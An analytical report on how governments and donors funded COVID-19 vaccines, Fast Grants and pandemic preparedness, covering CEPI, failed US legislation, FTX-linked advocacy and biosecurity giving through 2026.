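*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) gives the best accounting of public money for the mRNA vaccines. It traces the key inventions through patents and research papers to the government grants that funded them. The table lists its totals, in 2022 dollars, beside the two donor-backed grants to Moderna.

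| Funder and date | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, 1985–2019 | Research directly related to mRNA COVID-19 vaccines | $116 million |
| DARPA, the US defence research agency, before 2020 | Vaccine development at CureVac and Moderna | $72 million |
| BARDA, 2016 | Moderna's Zika vaccine | $148 million |
| Gates Foundation, 2016 | HIV antibodies at Moderna | Up to $20 million at first |
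| CEPI, January 2020 | Moderna's first COVID-19 doses | About $0.9 million |
| US government, January 2020 to March 2022 | Trials, research and manufacturing | $2.4 billion |
| US government, same period | Advance orders for 2 billion doses | $29.2 billion |

The US government spent $337 million before the pandemic, about 17 times the Gates Foundation's initial grant. The true ratio is probably higher, because Lalani and colleagues included only research directly linked to the vaccines in that figure. They found another $5.9 billion in NIH grants with an indirect link. They left out money from foundations, other governments and private investors. BioNTech, the German company that developed Pfizer's vaccine, raised $270 million from investors in a single funding round in 2018, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*.

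CEPI's first grant to Moderna was unusually well timed, but Moderna may not have needed it. Moderna was already working on the vaccine with the NIH, which later ran the first trial, and either of them could probably have found the $900,000 within days or weeks. If so, the grant only prevented a short delay.

Even that time may not have brought the first approval any closer. Pfizer and BioNTech, which CEPI did not fund, started human trials weeks after Moderna. Yet both vaccines entered final trials on 27 July, and Pfizer's first results came out on 9 November, a week before Moderna's, according to a timeline in Saville (2021), *Rapid Response Platforms for COVID-19 Vaccine*. The final trials took longer than any step CEPI's grant could have sped up, and they needed far more money.

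Much of that money came from Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The programme let companies run phases of development at the same time, and the government ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so a company would no longer lose a huge sum if its vaccine failed. No foundation could have taken on a risk of that size. Moderna alone received $10.8 billion from the US government, about 12,000 times CEPI's first grant, so by then another charitable dollar for Moderna would have made almost no difference.

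Donors have a better claim to some credit for the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which used a harmless chimpanzee virus to carry the genetic code for the coronavirus's spike protein into cells. Quartz reported that, over nearly two decades, governments gave at least £175 million to develop this method and charities such as Wellcome gave at least £53 million. The charities' share was about 23% of the identified money. Wellcome also helped Oxford set up a facility for making such vaccines, according to *mRNA and Adenoviral Vector Vaccine Platforms Utilized in COVID-19 Vaccines*.

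The Oxford team had already tested a MERS vaccine of the same design in people and knew it was safe. A British government grant of £2.6 million in March 2020 was enough to pay for early trials and a first million doses, according to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding*. The earlier money for the MERS vaccine had made that grant far more useful. Still, the British government had also supported the MERS vaccine and might have paid for more of the work if the charities had not.

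### What a month was worth

Even a small share of the credit for the COVID-19 vaccines could be worth a lot, because they saved so many lives. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. According to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*, the estimate rises to almost 20 million using excess deaths, which include those that officials missed.

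For a donor choosing when to give, the value of getting vaccines sooner matters more than their total value. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled what would have happened if every country they studied had started vaccinating 232 days earlier, 100 days after the release of the virus's genome. They estimated that this would have prevented another 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, and valued the years of life saved at $14.35 trillion.

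Spread evenly over the 232 days, that is about 1.08 million deaths for every 30 days. Suppose the work done before 2020 brought vaccination forward by a month, and the $200 million that the Gates Foundation and Wellcome pledged to CEPI accounted for 1% of that speedup. The two foundations would then have prevented about 10,800 deaths, at roughly $19,000 each. If their share was 0.1%, the cost would be about $190,000 per death prevented.

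A donor in 2017 did not know that a pandemic was coming. *Pandemic preparedness and response* cites a model that puts the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at 27.5% over ten years. Using that figure, the donor would have expected the same $200 million to prevent about 3,000 deaths, at $68,000 each, still assuming a 1% share of the credit. This estimate leaves out any benefit against smaller outbreaks, such as Ebola or Lassa fever, which CEPI was founded to fight.

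The 1% is a guess, and the cost per death prevented is proportional to it. The model also assumes that governments would have kept their restrictions for as long as they actually did. If governments had lifted restrictions sooner because people were vaccinated, the deaths prevented would fall to 5.76 million and each cost above would rise by about 45%. CEPI helped fund the study, although Barnsley and colleagues say they had full freedom in designing it.

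Vaccinating a month earlier also saves more lives at some times than at others. In Rio de Janeiro, starting 30 days earlier and vaccinating people about 25% faster could together have prevented about 32,000 deaths, or 45% of those that would otherwise have followed the start of vaccination, according to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*. The virus was killing many people there when the first doses arrived, and a month gained in a quiet period would have saved far fewer.

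The dollar values need even more care because the method assigns a higher dollar value to a year of life where incomes are higher. As a result, rich countries account for 54% of the $14.35 trillion but only 16% of the deaths that faster vaccines would have prevented. A donor who values lives equally should use the number of deaths prevented instead.

### Vaccines that failed and doses that came late

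Of the four developers CEPI backed in January 2020, only Moderna produced a COVID-19 vaccine that regulators approved. Inovio and Queensland, whose existing contracts CEPI had cited in its first announcement, both failed. Moderna was a new partner, and the US government had paid for much of its preparation. CEPI's early contracts were therefore a poor guide to which vaccine would work, though they gave its staff practice in choosing developers and paying them quickly.

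CEPI did well overall because it backed many kinds of vaccine. Of the 14 it backed, seven have been approved in at least one country. The funders of the US climate campaign had relied heavily on one plan for Congress, and got little for their money when it failed. CEPI could succeed even if half its vaccines failed, because a single good vaccine was worth more than the whole portfolio cost.

CEPI had less success getting doses to poor countries. It led COVAX, a programme to buy vaccines and share them among countries, with the World Health Organization and Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. In February 2021 Saville, who ran CEPI's vaccine research, said COVAX was on track to provide 2 billion doses. But rich countries with 14% of the world's population had bought 51% of the doses in advance. By the end of the year, more than 40 countries had not reached COVAX's target of vaccinating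 20% of their people, and more than 90 had missed the World Health Organization's target of 40%.

COVAX eventually delivered almost 2 billion doses, which CEPI says saved about 2.7 million lives. Many of the doses came too late. Watson estimated that meeting the World Health Organization's vaccination targets would have prevented roughly one in five COVID-19 deaths in low-income countries.

Research money alone could not have fixed this. CEPI had negotiated first refusal on potentially more than a billion doses of the vaccines it supported, but that right was of little use until factories had doses to sell. Barnsley and colleagues estimate that removing supply shortages and strengthening health systems, on top of the faster start, would have raised deaths prevented from 8.33 million to 11.01 million. Factories and clinics take years to build, so someone would have had to start paying for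 them well before 2020, when hardly anyone outside the field was worried about a pandemic.

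## Fast Grants and other giving during the COVID-19 emergency

Fast Grants is probably the best evidence that donations made after a crisis has begun can still do a lot of good. The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, started it in April 2020 and promised scientists a decision on emergency funding within 48 hours. By the end of the year, it had raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants.

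### How Fast Grants worked

Cowen and Collison came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute call in March 2020, according to Fortune (2023). They thought the NIH was moving too slowly, and leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing federal grants on the new virus. Cowen and Collison were able to launch the programme about ten days after the call, partly because Cowen already ran a small-grants programme, Emergent Ventures, at George Mason University. Fast Grants started with more than $10 million, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures* (2020). The founders later described the programme in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), published by the venture capital firm a16z.

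The Fast Grants application took less than 30 minutes. According to the program's *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to run their own research at an academic institution, already be working on a project that could help within six months, and need more money to finish it. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000.

Twenty scientists, most of them early in their careers, reviewed the applications. At least three read each application that won funding, but they did not have to agree. The founders looked for projects that one or two reviewers badly wanted to fund. According to the founders, 10 to 20 people typically review a successful NIH application, and the NIH takes 200 to 600 days to decide, which was too long for a project that had to help within six months.

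The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. Eight days after the announcement, they had made 40 awards worth about $7 million and turned down nearly 4,000 applicants, according to Marginal Revolution's *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (2020). They eventually received more than 6,000 applications and funded about 4% of them, with an average grant of roughly $190,000.

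Some decisions took longer than two days. Jonathon Maguire, who studies children's health in Toronto, applied on 6 April, heard back on 16 April and had the money on 20 April (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). This was still much faster than an ordinary grant.

The programme also had low overheads. Each reviewer worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, four part-time staff did the rest of the work, and the university centre that hosted it kept less than 3% of the money.

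### What the grants paid for

The best-known result is SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test from Yale that uses saliva instead of a nasal swab. Swabs and people trained to use them were scarce in 2020. US regulators had approved the test by August, according to George Mason University's *Yale-sponsored COVID-19 test was partially funded by Fast Grant program* (2020).

Fast Grants' founders say that Yale's School of Public Health had not provided money in time, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. But the National Basketball Association and its players' union also helped pay for the test. They badly needed quick testing to keep their season going, so they might have paid the whole cost if Fast Grants had not existed.

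The largest grant was for the TOGETHER trial, which tested existing drugs on people with COVID-19. In October 2021 its researchers reported that fluvoxamine, a widely available antidepressant, reduced hospital admissions by up to 30%. That figure includes patients whom doctors kept in an emergency unit for COVID-19. Fewer patients died on the drug than on the placebo (17 against 25), but the difference could be due to chance.

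Edward Mills, who co-led the trial, said in The Hospitalist's *Antidepressant may cut COVID-19-related hospitalization* that the total budget was under $8 million for 4,000 patients and nine treatments, or less than $900,000 per treatment. Another foundation paid part of the budget. Mills also told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have supported the trial.

Other grants filled gaps that larger funders had left. Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies materials to biology laboratories, was short of money after many of them closed, and a grant helped keep it running. When new variants spread in late 2020, Fast Grants paid laboratories to sequence virus samples. The founders say this helped increase sequencing to track the virus in the United States about sixfold.

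Some of the work came too late to matter much in this pandemic. John Bell's team in Ottawa normally uses viruses to attack cancer, and could not spend its cancer funding on COVID-19. With a Fast Grant, it developed a vaccine that produced a strong immune response in mice and monkeys, but it published the results in December 2021, a year after other vaccines came into use. The project also produced a tool for finding drugs that stop the virus entering cells, and its early data helped Bell win a major grant from the Canadian government. Maguire's study later received government money too, so Fast Grants appears to have helped attract some public funding.

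### What recipients said about the money

When the founders surveyed recipients in 2021, 64% of respondents said their work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by "a few months". The founders did not say how many people responded, but even if every recipient answered, 64% would be only about 170 people.

If those answers are right, very little of the money displaced other funding. But the recipients were judging a funder that was still making grants and might support them again, so they had little reason to say its money had made no difference. They were also guessing what other funders would have done.

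The eligibility rules make the 64% harder to interpret. Every applicant had to be working on a COVID-19 project already, so most projects had started without Fast Grants. Some of the 64% may have meant that they could not have finished the project, or could not have done the part that the grant covered.

The founders' own estimate is more cautious than their survey results. They told a16z that most recipients might well have found money eventually, and their best guess was that the programme sped up some important work by perhaps six months. That could still be very valuable when thousands of people were dying every day, but only if the work led to something doctors or officials could use.

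A better test would compare the weakest projects that Fast Grants funded with the strongest ones it rejected. If most of the rejected projects had found money elsewhere within weeks, the grants would have changed much less than recipients thought. Fast Grants rejected more than 5,000 applications, which would give this comparison plenty of cases. It also put some rejected applicants in touch with other funders, and expected them to receive more than $5 million that way.

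Some evidence does not depend on the survey. In May 2020 the press office at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that the NIH had not yet funded any of the university's many COVID-19 proposals. A Berkeley scientist who received a Fast Grant that April probably had few other sources of funding.

Public money did arrive later. *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic* counts 2,401 NIH grants worth $4.2 billion between January 2020 and December 2021, more than 80 times what Fast Grants raised. The NIH also set up its own temporary fast programme, RADx, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*. Some governments were quicker. The British government first asked researchers for COVID-19 proposals in February 2020, according to *How COVID-19 has changed medical research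 funding*, about two months before Fast Grants opened.

The value of a quick decision seems to have fallen within months. When Fast Grants opened a second round in July 2020, it extended the time for review to up to 14 days. By then many of the obvious projects were under way, and the organisers thought closer study of each application was often worth the delay.

### Where most COVID-19 donations went

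Fast Grants was a tiny part of the philanthropic response to COVID-19. Candid, which collects data on charitable giving, tracked $20.2 billion for the pandemic in 2020, about 400 times what Fast Grants raised. The table shows who gave the $20.2 billion, according to *Philanthropy and COVID-19* (2021), by Candid and the Center for Disaster Philanthropy.

| Donors | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and their foundations | $9.4 billion | 44% |
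| Wealthy individuals | $5.8 billion | 27% |
| Independent foundations | $4.7 billion | 22% |
| Public charities and other foundations | $1.5 billion | 7% |

The rows add up to more than $20.2 billion because some donors gave to others on the list. MacKenzie Scott gave about $4 billion, mostly without conditions on how charities could use the money.

The total includes pledges as well as payments, and is based on a broad definition of COVID-19 giving. Wells Fargo, for example, pledged $400 million in processing fees to help small businesses. The Rockefeller Foundation pledged $1 billion over three years for a recovery plan that covered renewable energy in developing countries as well as vaccines and public health.

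For about 63% of the money, donors either did not name a recipient or did not say how much each would get. Of the rest, the largest share (28%) went to human services, such as food banks, and 26% went to health organisations. Gavi received $415 million, and the American food bank network Feeding America received $127 million.

Little of the disaster giving in 2020 was for future outbreaks. *Measuring the State of Disaster Philanthropy 2022* (2022), by Candid and the Center for Disaster Philanthropy, found that foundations and public charities gave $5.2 billion for disasters of all kinds that year. This total leaves out pledges, company programmes and gifts from wealthy individuals, as Sato explains in *What happened in 2020 disaster philanthropy beyond COVID-19* (2022). Epidemics received 96% of the money. By purpose, response and relief received 90%, and no other purpose, including preparedness,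 received more than 5%.

In 2019 preparedness received $58 million of the $352 million in disaster funding, or about 16%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Disaster Funding Totaled $352 Million in 2019* (2021). Its share therefore fell sharply in 2020, but the amount may still have grown, since 5% of $5.2 billion is $260 million.

The 90% figure probably overstates relief. Candid's researchers counted a COVID-19 grant as response and relief unless its description said otherwise, so the category could include vaccine research that will help in a later pandemic. The Gates Foundation was the largest donor in this count, with $486 million, and much of its money went to tests, treatments and vaccines. But even if much of the 90% went to research, most of that research was aimed at the virus already spreading.

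Donors had good reasons to pay for relief, since people who had lost their jobs needed food that month. Donors can also fund relief well at short notice, because food banks already exist and can buy more food within days. But the government spent far more on relief. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency alone distributed $49 billion for COVID-19 in 2020, more than twice the philanthropy that Candid tracked.

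COVID-19 funding fell 31% between 2020 and 2021, according to a survey of foundations reported in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Disaster Giving Goes Mostly to Immediate Relief, Not Prevention or Long-Term Recovery* (2023). Before COVID-19, the largest recent surge in giving for an epidemic was the $158 million that donors gave after the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

### What had to be ready besides money

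The founders of Fast Grants raised its money during the pandemic, with no reserve set aside beforehand. Several people gave a million dollars or more without speaking to the founders. Few organisations contributed. The founders suspect that organisations found the project too unusual, while individuals were more willing to risk looking foolish.

That weakens the case for setting money aside years in advance, at least for donors rich enough to give millions within a week. Fast Grants mostly needed people and systems to be in place beforehand. The scientists already had laboratories, staff and years of training, much of it publicly funded. Emergent Ventures already had a way to send out money quickly, and the founders knew enough researchers to assemble a panel. A donor with $50 million but none of these would have spent the first months of the pandemic looking for them.

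A reserve could still have helped, because Fast Grants was short of money even after its early success. The Audacious Project, one of its donors, said on its mid-2020 page *Fast Grants* that its donation would pay for the second round of applications. Fast Grants later stopped taking applications because it had received so many good ones, and said it would start again if it could raise more money. A donor with cash available then could have funded good projects almost at once.

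This is the strongest argument in the record for keeping money ready for a crisis. Reviewers had already checked the projects, scientists were ready to start, and the NIH had not yet caught up. Another dollar might have done almost as much good as the average dollar Fast Grants had already spent. How long that remained true is unclear, because the founders have not reported how good the best rejected projects were.

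The same opportunity may come up again if public funders stay slow. Cowen told Borthwick that governments and foundations wanted to learn from Fast Grants but had built up layers of bureaucracy that were hard to change. Mills doubted that large agencies could copy the program.

### What late money could not speed up

The founders say that Fast Grants did not affect when vaccines arrived. Vaccine developers relied on research from before 2020, and Moderna's first human trial had begun by the time Fast Grants opened.

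Drug trials should have been easier to speed up, because doctors already knew that many existing drugs were safe. Fast Grants funded several trials of these drugs in the United States, but very few took place. University ethics boards were slow to approve them even during the emergency, and recruiting patients was slow and expensive. More than a year into the pandemic, researchers had completed US trials of only ten drugs for COVID-19. The TOGETHER team had more success recruiting in Brazil.

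Paying many separate teams quickly can also produce trials too small to give clear answers. Fast Grants' list of projects includes a Johns Hopkins effort to combine data from COVID-19 trials because most were small or repeated one another. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, a review of lessons from the pandemic, calls for faster and more flexible funding. It also quotes a trial leader who wanted governments to make large, simple studies a national priority. Health services and regulators would help set them up, which a private funder can't arrange in 48 hours.

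Fast Grants also could do little to bring new people into the field, since it accepted only scientists who already ran their own research and had a COVID-19 project. That rule made sense when a grant had to produce results within six months. A donor who wanted more virologists, or hospitals that already had a trial plan and ethics approval, would have had to start paying for them before the outbreak.

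## Pandemic preparedness money after COVID-19

COVID-19 gave governments a strong reason to fund pandemic preparedness. By September 2021 it had killed at least 642,000 Americans, and one estimate put its cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Officials proposed large new programmes, but governments funded only a small part of them. Private funding for biosecurity later grew fast, though mostly after 2024, when many donors were also worried about AI.

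### Funding after earlier outbreaks

The cycle of panic and neglect comes from how outbreaks affect politics. When a disease frightens voters, they demand action, and politicians approve a large emergency sum, most of it for that disease. Once the outbreak ends, preparedness has to compete for money every year with programmes whose benefits voters can see. Even a successful programme is hard to defend, because the outbreaks it prevents go unnoticed.

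US grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies followed this pattern. Congress provided about $940 million in 2002, soon after the anthrax letters, but only $675 million in 2020, a cut of about half after inflation.

A new outbreak can also use up the money left over from the last one. In December 2014, Congress approved $5.4 billion to fight Ebola and prepare for later outbreaks. In February 2016, as Zika spread through the Americas, President Obama asked for another $1.9 billion. Congress took until September to approve $1.1 billion, and in the meantime the administration moved more than $500 million of the Ebola money to Zika.

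According to the essay *Human survival is a policy choice*, Bill Gates called for large US investments after Ebola and again in 2017 and 2018, with little result. But CEPI, which was part of the response to Ebola, had multi-year pledges and its own staff, so it still existed when COVID-19 arrived.

### The $65 billion plan

In 2021 the White House first proposed $30 billion for pandemic preparedness as part of Build Back Better, President Biden's social spending and climate bill. That September it published a much fuller plan. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, put its cost at $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years. He compared the effort to the Apollo programme and wanted a "Mission Control" office to run it.

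The plan included $24.2 billion to develop a vaccine for each family of viruses, according to *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP argued that if a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 comes once a century, preventing all such pandemics is worth up to $160 billion a year. The plan would have cost about $6.5 billion a year over ten years, so it would have paid for itself if it reduced the expected loss by about 4%.

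The White House asked Congress to include at least $15 billion for pandemic preparedness in Build Back Better as a first payment, and Lander said he was "very optimistic". Democrats in Congress had already discussed reducing the amount to as little as $5 billion, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*.

KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) compares two versions of the bill. Between September and November, the whole package shrank by half, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. Pandemic preparedness fell by 81%, from $15.8 billion to $3 billion. (The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* gives $10 billion for the later version, probably because it also counts $7 billion for the general work of health departments.)

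Congress never approved even that money. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia whose vote the party needed, rejected the bill in December 2021. When Democrats revived parts of it as the Inflation Reduction Act the next summer, they left out pandemic preparedness.

In March 2022 the White House tried again with a larger request. The Biden Administration's *Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) asked for $88.2 billion over five years in mandatory funding, which does not depend on Congress approving a new sum each year. NACCHO, the association of county and city health officials, noted that Congress would first have to pass a law creating the programme, which it never did.

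Congress did pass a smaller law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in December 2022. It created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which the next administration left largely unstaffed in 2025. IFP had complained that an early draft required officials to report annually on progress towards new vaccines and drugs but gave them no money to develop any.

In 2023 the administration funded better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments with $5 billion that Congress had already approved for the emergency. By March 2024 Congress was taking such money back. Axios (2024) reported that a spending package added $65 million for BARDA, $15 million for the national stockpile and $10 million for medical supply chains, but cancelled $4.3 billion in COVID-19 funding, almost 50 times the three increases combined.

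### Why Congress cut the money

Democrats had to halve the bill to win over their most reluctant members, so its programmes were competing with each other. Pandemic preparedness had few organised supporters, so legislators could cut its money without angering many people. The American Prospect reported that some experts thought its low profile might help it pass, since $30 billion was less than 1% of the original bill.

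The pattern of cuts supports this explanation. Money for health departments, clinics, teaching hospitals and other parts of the public health system fell by 55%, compared with 81% for preparedness, according to KFF. Those institutions employ people in every state who can call their representatives, while the people who would benefit from a vaccine against an unknown virus do not yet know who they are.

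Climate spending in the same bill did much better, though it still fell from about $555 billion in Biden's October 2021 outline to about $370 billion in the final law. Climate policy had support from companies that would profit from tax credits, a large activist movement and foundations that had spent billions of dollars on climate. It was also a central promise of Biden's campaign, so philanthropy explains only part of the difference.

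Many legislators may also have felt they had already paid for pandemics. Congress had approved trillions of dollars in relief since March 2020, and a reporter on the September 2021 call asked whether the White House could reuse some of it. Relief money mostly paid for the COVID-19 emergency rather than preparation for future pandemics, but advocates did not have time to explain the distinction.

### Guarding Against Pandemics

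Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former congressional aide, founded Guarding Against Pandemics, the main group campaigning for pandemic preparedness money, in July 2020. His brother Sam, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded it. *Before FTX collapse, founder poured millions into pandemic prevention* (Diamond, 2022) estimated that the brothers and their network had spent at least $70 million on preventing pandemics since October 2021.

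Lobbying was a small part of that. Guarding Against Pandemics spent just over $1 million on lobbying in a year, though it hired at least 26 lobbyists, including a former senior aide to Manchin. Protect Our Future, a political committee that the brothers supported, spent about $28 million on Democratic candidates who might champion the issue. The network spent more than $11 million supporting one of them, the biosecurity researcher Carrick Flynn, who received less than 19% of the vote in an Oregon primary.

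The journalist Theodore Schleifer wrote in 2022 that the push in Congress had "basically failed". The brothers then turned to a California ballot measure to fund pandemic prevention. Their lobbying group gave it $12 million, and Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy added $9.5 million. The measure did not make the 2022 ballot and never reached voters.

Most of the known spending came too late to affect the most important decision. Democrats were discussing deep cuts to the preparedness money by the summer of 2021, before the period that Diamond's estimate covers. The network had money but little time to build alliances. One pandemic expert told Diamond that the brothers seemed sincere but had no clear goals.

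The health care campaigners of 2009 used their $47 million for local organising. The Bankman-Fried network spent more than that in about a year, but much of it went on elections, research grants and a ballot measure. A coalition of nurses, local health officials and bereaved families might have made the cuts to preparedness money harder to pass, but it would have needed to exist by early 2021.

### The money lost with FTX

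FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and most of the network's pandemic work stopped within days. The FTX Future Fund, an affiliated foundation, had promised more than $25 million for biosecurity, compared with $30 million in biosecurity grants from Coefficient Giving in 2024. The Future Fund's largest reported biosecurity commitment was $10 million to HelixNano, a start-up working on coronavirus vaccines. The fund's staff resigned and warned that they would probably be unable to honour many grants, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

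Some recipients lost money they had already received. The Bankman-Fried family's foundation had promised the news organisation ProPublica $5 million over three years for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. Because of the fraud allegations against Sam Bankman-Fried, ProPublica ended the relationship and said it would return the $1.6 million it had received (ProPublica, 2022).

Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees in biosecurity and its other long-term areas to apply for funding. It said it would judge them by its usual standard and did not guarantee them money. This made the field even more dependent on one funder. A donor with spare cash that winter could have kept good teams together while they looked for permanent funding, much as Founders Pledge later did for the climate policy staff who lost their jobs at Breakthrough Energy.

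### International appeals

Governments gave more to international preparedness after COVID-19 than before it, but much less than organisers wanted. *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* (Ravelo, 2022) reported that CEPI sought $3.5 billion in March 2022 and raised just over $1.5 billion. That was twice the roughly $750 million it had raised before the pandemic. CEPI had just helped to produce several successful vaccines, so few organisations could have made a better case for funding.

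The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which opened in 2022, pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries. The bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. By late 2025 the fund had raised about $3 billion in total, an average of roughly a tenth of the estimated gap each year.

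The table compares the main appeals since 2021 with their results. Gavi's appeal is mostly for routine childhood vaccines, but Gavi also keeps emergency stockpiles and pays for vaccines in outbreaks.

| Appeal | Sum sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House plan, 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years, with at least $15 billion at once | The bill for the first payment failed |
| White House budget, 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Congress did not create the programme |
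| CEPI, 2022 | $3.5 billion | Just over $1.5 billion |
| Pandemic Fund, from 2022 | Estimated gap of $10.5 billion a year | About $3 billion in total by late 2025 |
| Gavi, for 2026–30 | $11.9 billion | About $9 billion in pledges |
| CEPI, for 2027–31 | At least $2.5 billion in new money | $240 million from three countries in September 2026 |

The Gavi figures come from its *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026). CEPI's latest appeal is still open. CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its next five years and started the appeal with $1.1 billion, some of it carried over from earlier donations, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats*. CEPI (2026) announced the $240 million from Norway, the United Kingdom and Ethiopia days before a United Nations meeting on pandemics. Britain's share is up to £100 million, compared with the £160 million it pledged in 2022.

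### Cancelled vaccines and an unfinished treaty

In 2025 the US government cut its support for mRNA, the technology behind the first COVID-19 vaccines. In May it cancelled a contract worth about $590 million, signed that January, for Moderna to develop vaccines against pandemic flu. In August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu. That is a weak reason to abandon them, because a vaccine that doesn't prevent every infection can still prevent most deaths.

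Donors replaced a small part of the money. In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay Moderna up to $54.3 million for a final trial of its bird flu vaccine, about 9% of the value of the cancelled contract. This grant probably did more good than CEPI's first COVID-19 grant to Moderna, because the company's main funder had just withdrawn. But a charity can pay for a trial much more easily than it can order vaccines for a whole country.

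The United States also closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and said it would stop funding Gavi. Other rich countries were moving money from aid to defence. In Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, its chief executive warned that the funding model for protecting the world from outbreaks was "collapsing".

Negotiations over new international rules have gone slowly. WHO members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but it cannot take effect until countries finish an annex. The annex would require countries to share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens quickly, and in return give them fair access to the resulting vaccines and drugs. This might have eased the delays that COVAX faced in 2021. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic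 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). One of the agreement's original negotiators has warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)).

### Ebola in 2026

Some of these gaps have done harm during an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November 2026, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The species responsible, Bundibugyo, had caused only two small known outbreaks before. The existing Ebola vaccines target a different species, and Bundibugyo still had no licensed vaccine in September, when CEPI published *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

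CEPI reacted quickly, as it had in January 2020, and committed money to three vaccines in June. But the developers had more work left than Moderna did in 2020. In August CEPI promised up to $16.5 million for a fifth vaccine, which still needed preclinical development before a first human trial (CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026)).

That price gives a rough idea of what preparing earlier would have cost. Taking one vaccine for each of 20 neglected viruses through the same early steps would cost about $330 million, less than a quarter of what CEPI raised in 2022. The true cost would be higher, because many vaccines fail and CEPI is backing five for this virus alone. Most of the 20 vaccines would never be needed, which makes the work hard to fund when there is no outbreak.

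Governments are again paying for emergency response. Britain alone is giving £78 million to the Ebola response, nearly as much as it promised CEPI for five years. According to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026), Britain also supports a World Bank plan that would get emergency money for vaccines and treatments to countries sooner, at the first warning signs. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention argues in allAfrica's *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) that emergency money alone is not enough.

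### COVID-19, AI and private biosecurity money

Private funding has recently grown much faster than public funding. Coefficient Giving made $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September.

COVID-19 probably explains little of that growth directly. Coefficient Giving spent less than $100 million on biosecurity between 2015 and February 2020, or at most about $20 million a year. Its 2024 total was only about $10 million above that yearly average. The next $120 million of growth came in less than two years, long after public alarm had faded. If COVID-19 caused all of the first increase and none of the second, it accounts for less than a tenth of the total growth.

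Concern about AI fits the timing better. Newer AI models might help someone design or make a dangerous pathogen, and both Gavi and CEPI now mention AI when they appeal for money. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* also lists AI, along with advances in biology, among the reasons the danger is growing.

However, Coefficient Giving has not said how much of its biosecurity growth is due to AI. It cites the possible arrival of very powerful AI within a few years as a reason for urgency specifically in its AI work. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Its giving to global health and farm animals is growing too, so some of the growth in biosecurity may reflect a larger budget.

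COVID-19 may also have had a delayed effect on funding, because it drew people into biosecurity who needed several years to train and start organisations. A funder can't give $150 million a year to a field that has too few people to use it. For example, the students Open Philanthropy funded at Johns Hopkins in 2020 were due to finish their doctorates in about 2024. If so, the pandemic increased the amount of money the field could use, and funders later provided that money because they were worried about AI.

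Because Coefficient Giving has grown, a grant made now in the areas it covers, such as preparing for engineered pandemics, is more likely to replace another donor's money. The gaps that governments have left, such as vaccine trials and disease surveillance in poor countries, are much larger. A grant there is less likely to replace other donations but may also be too small to make much difference.

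### Whether advocates could have won more

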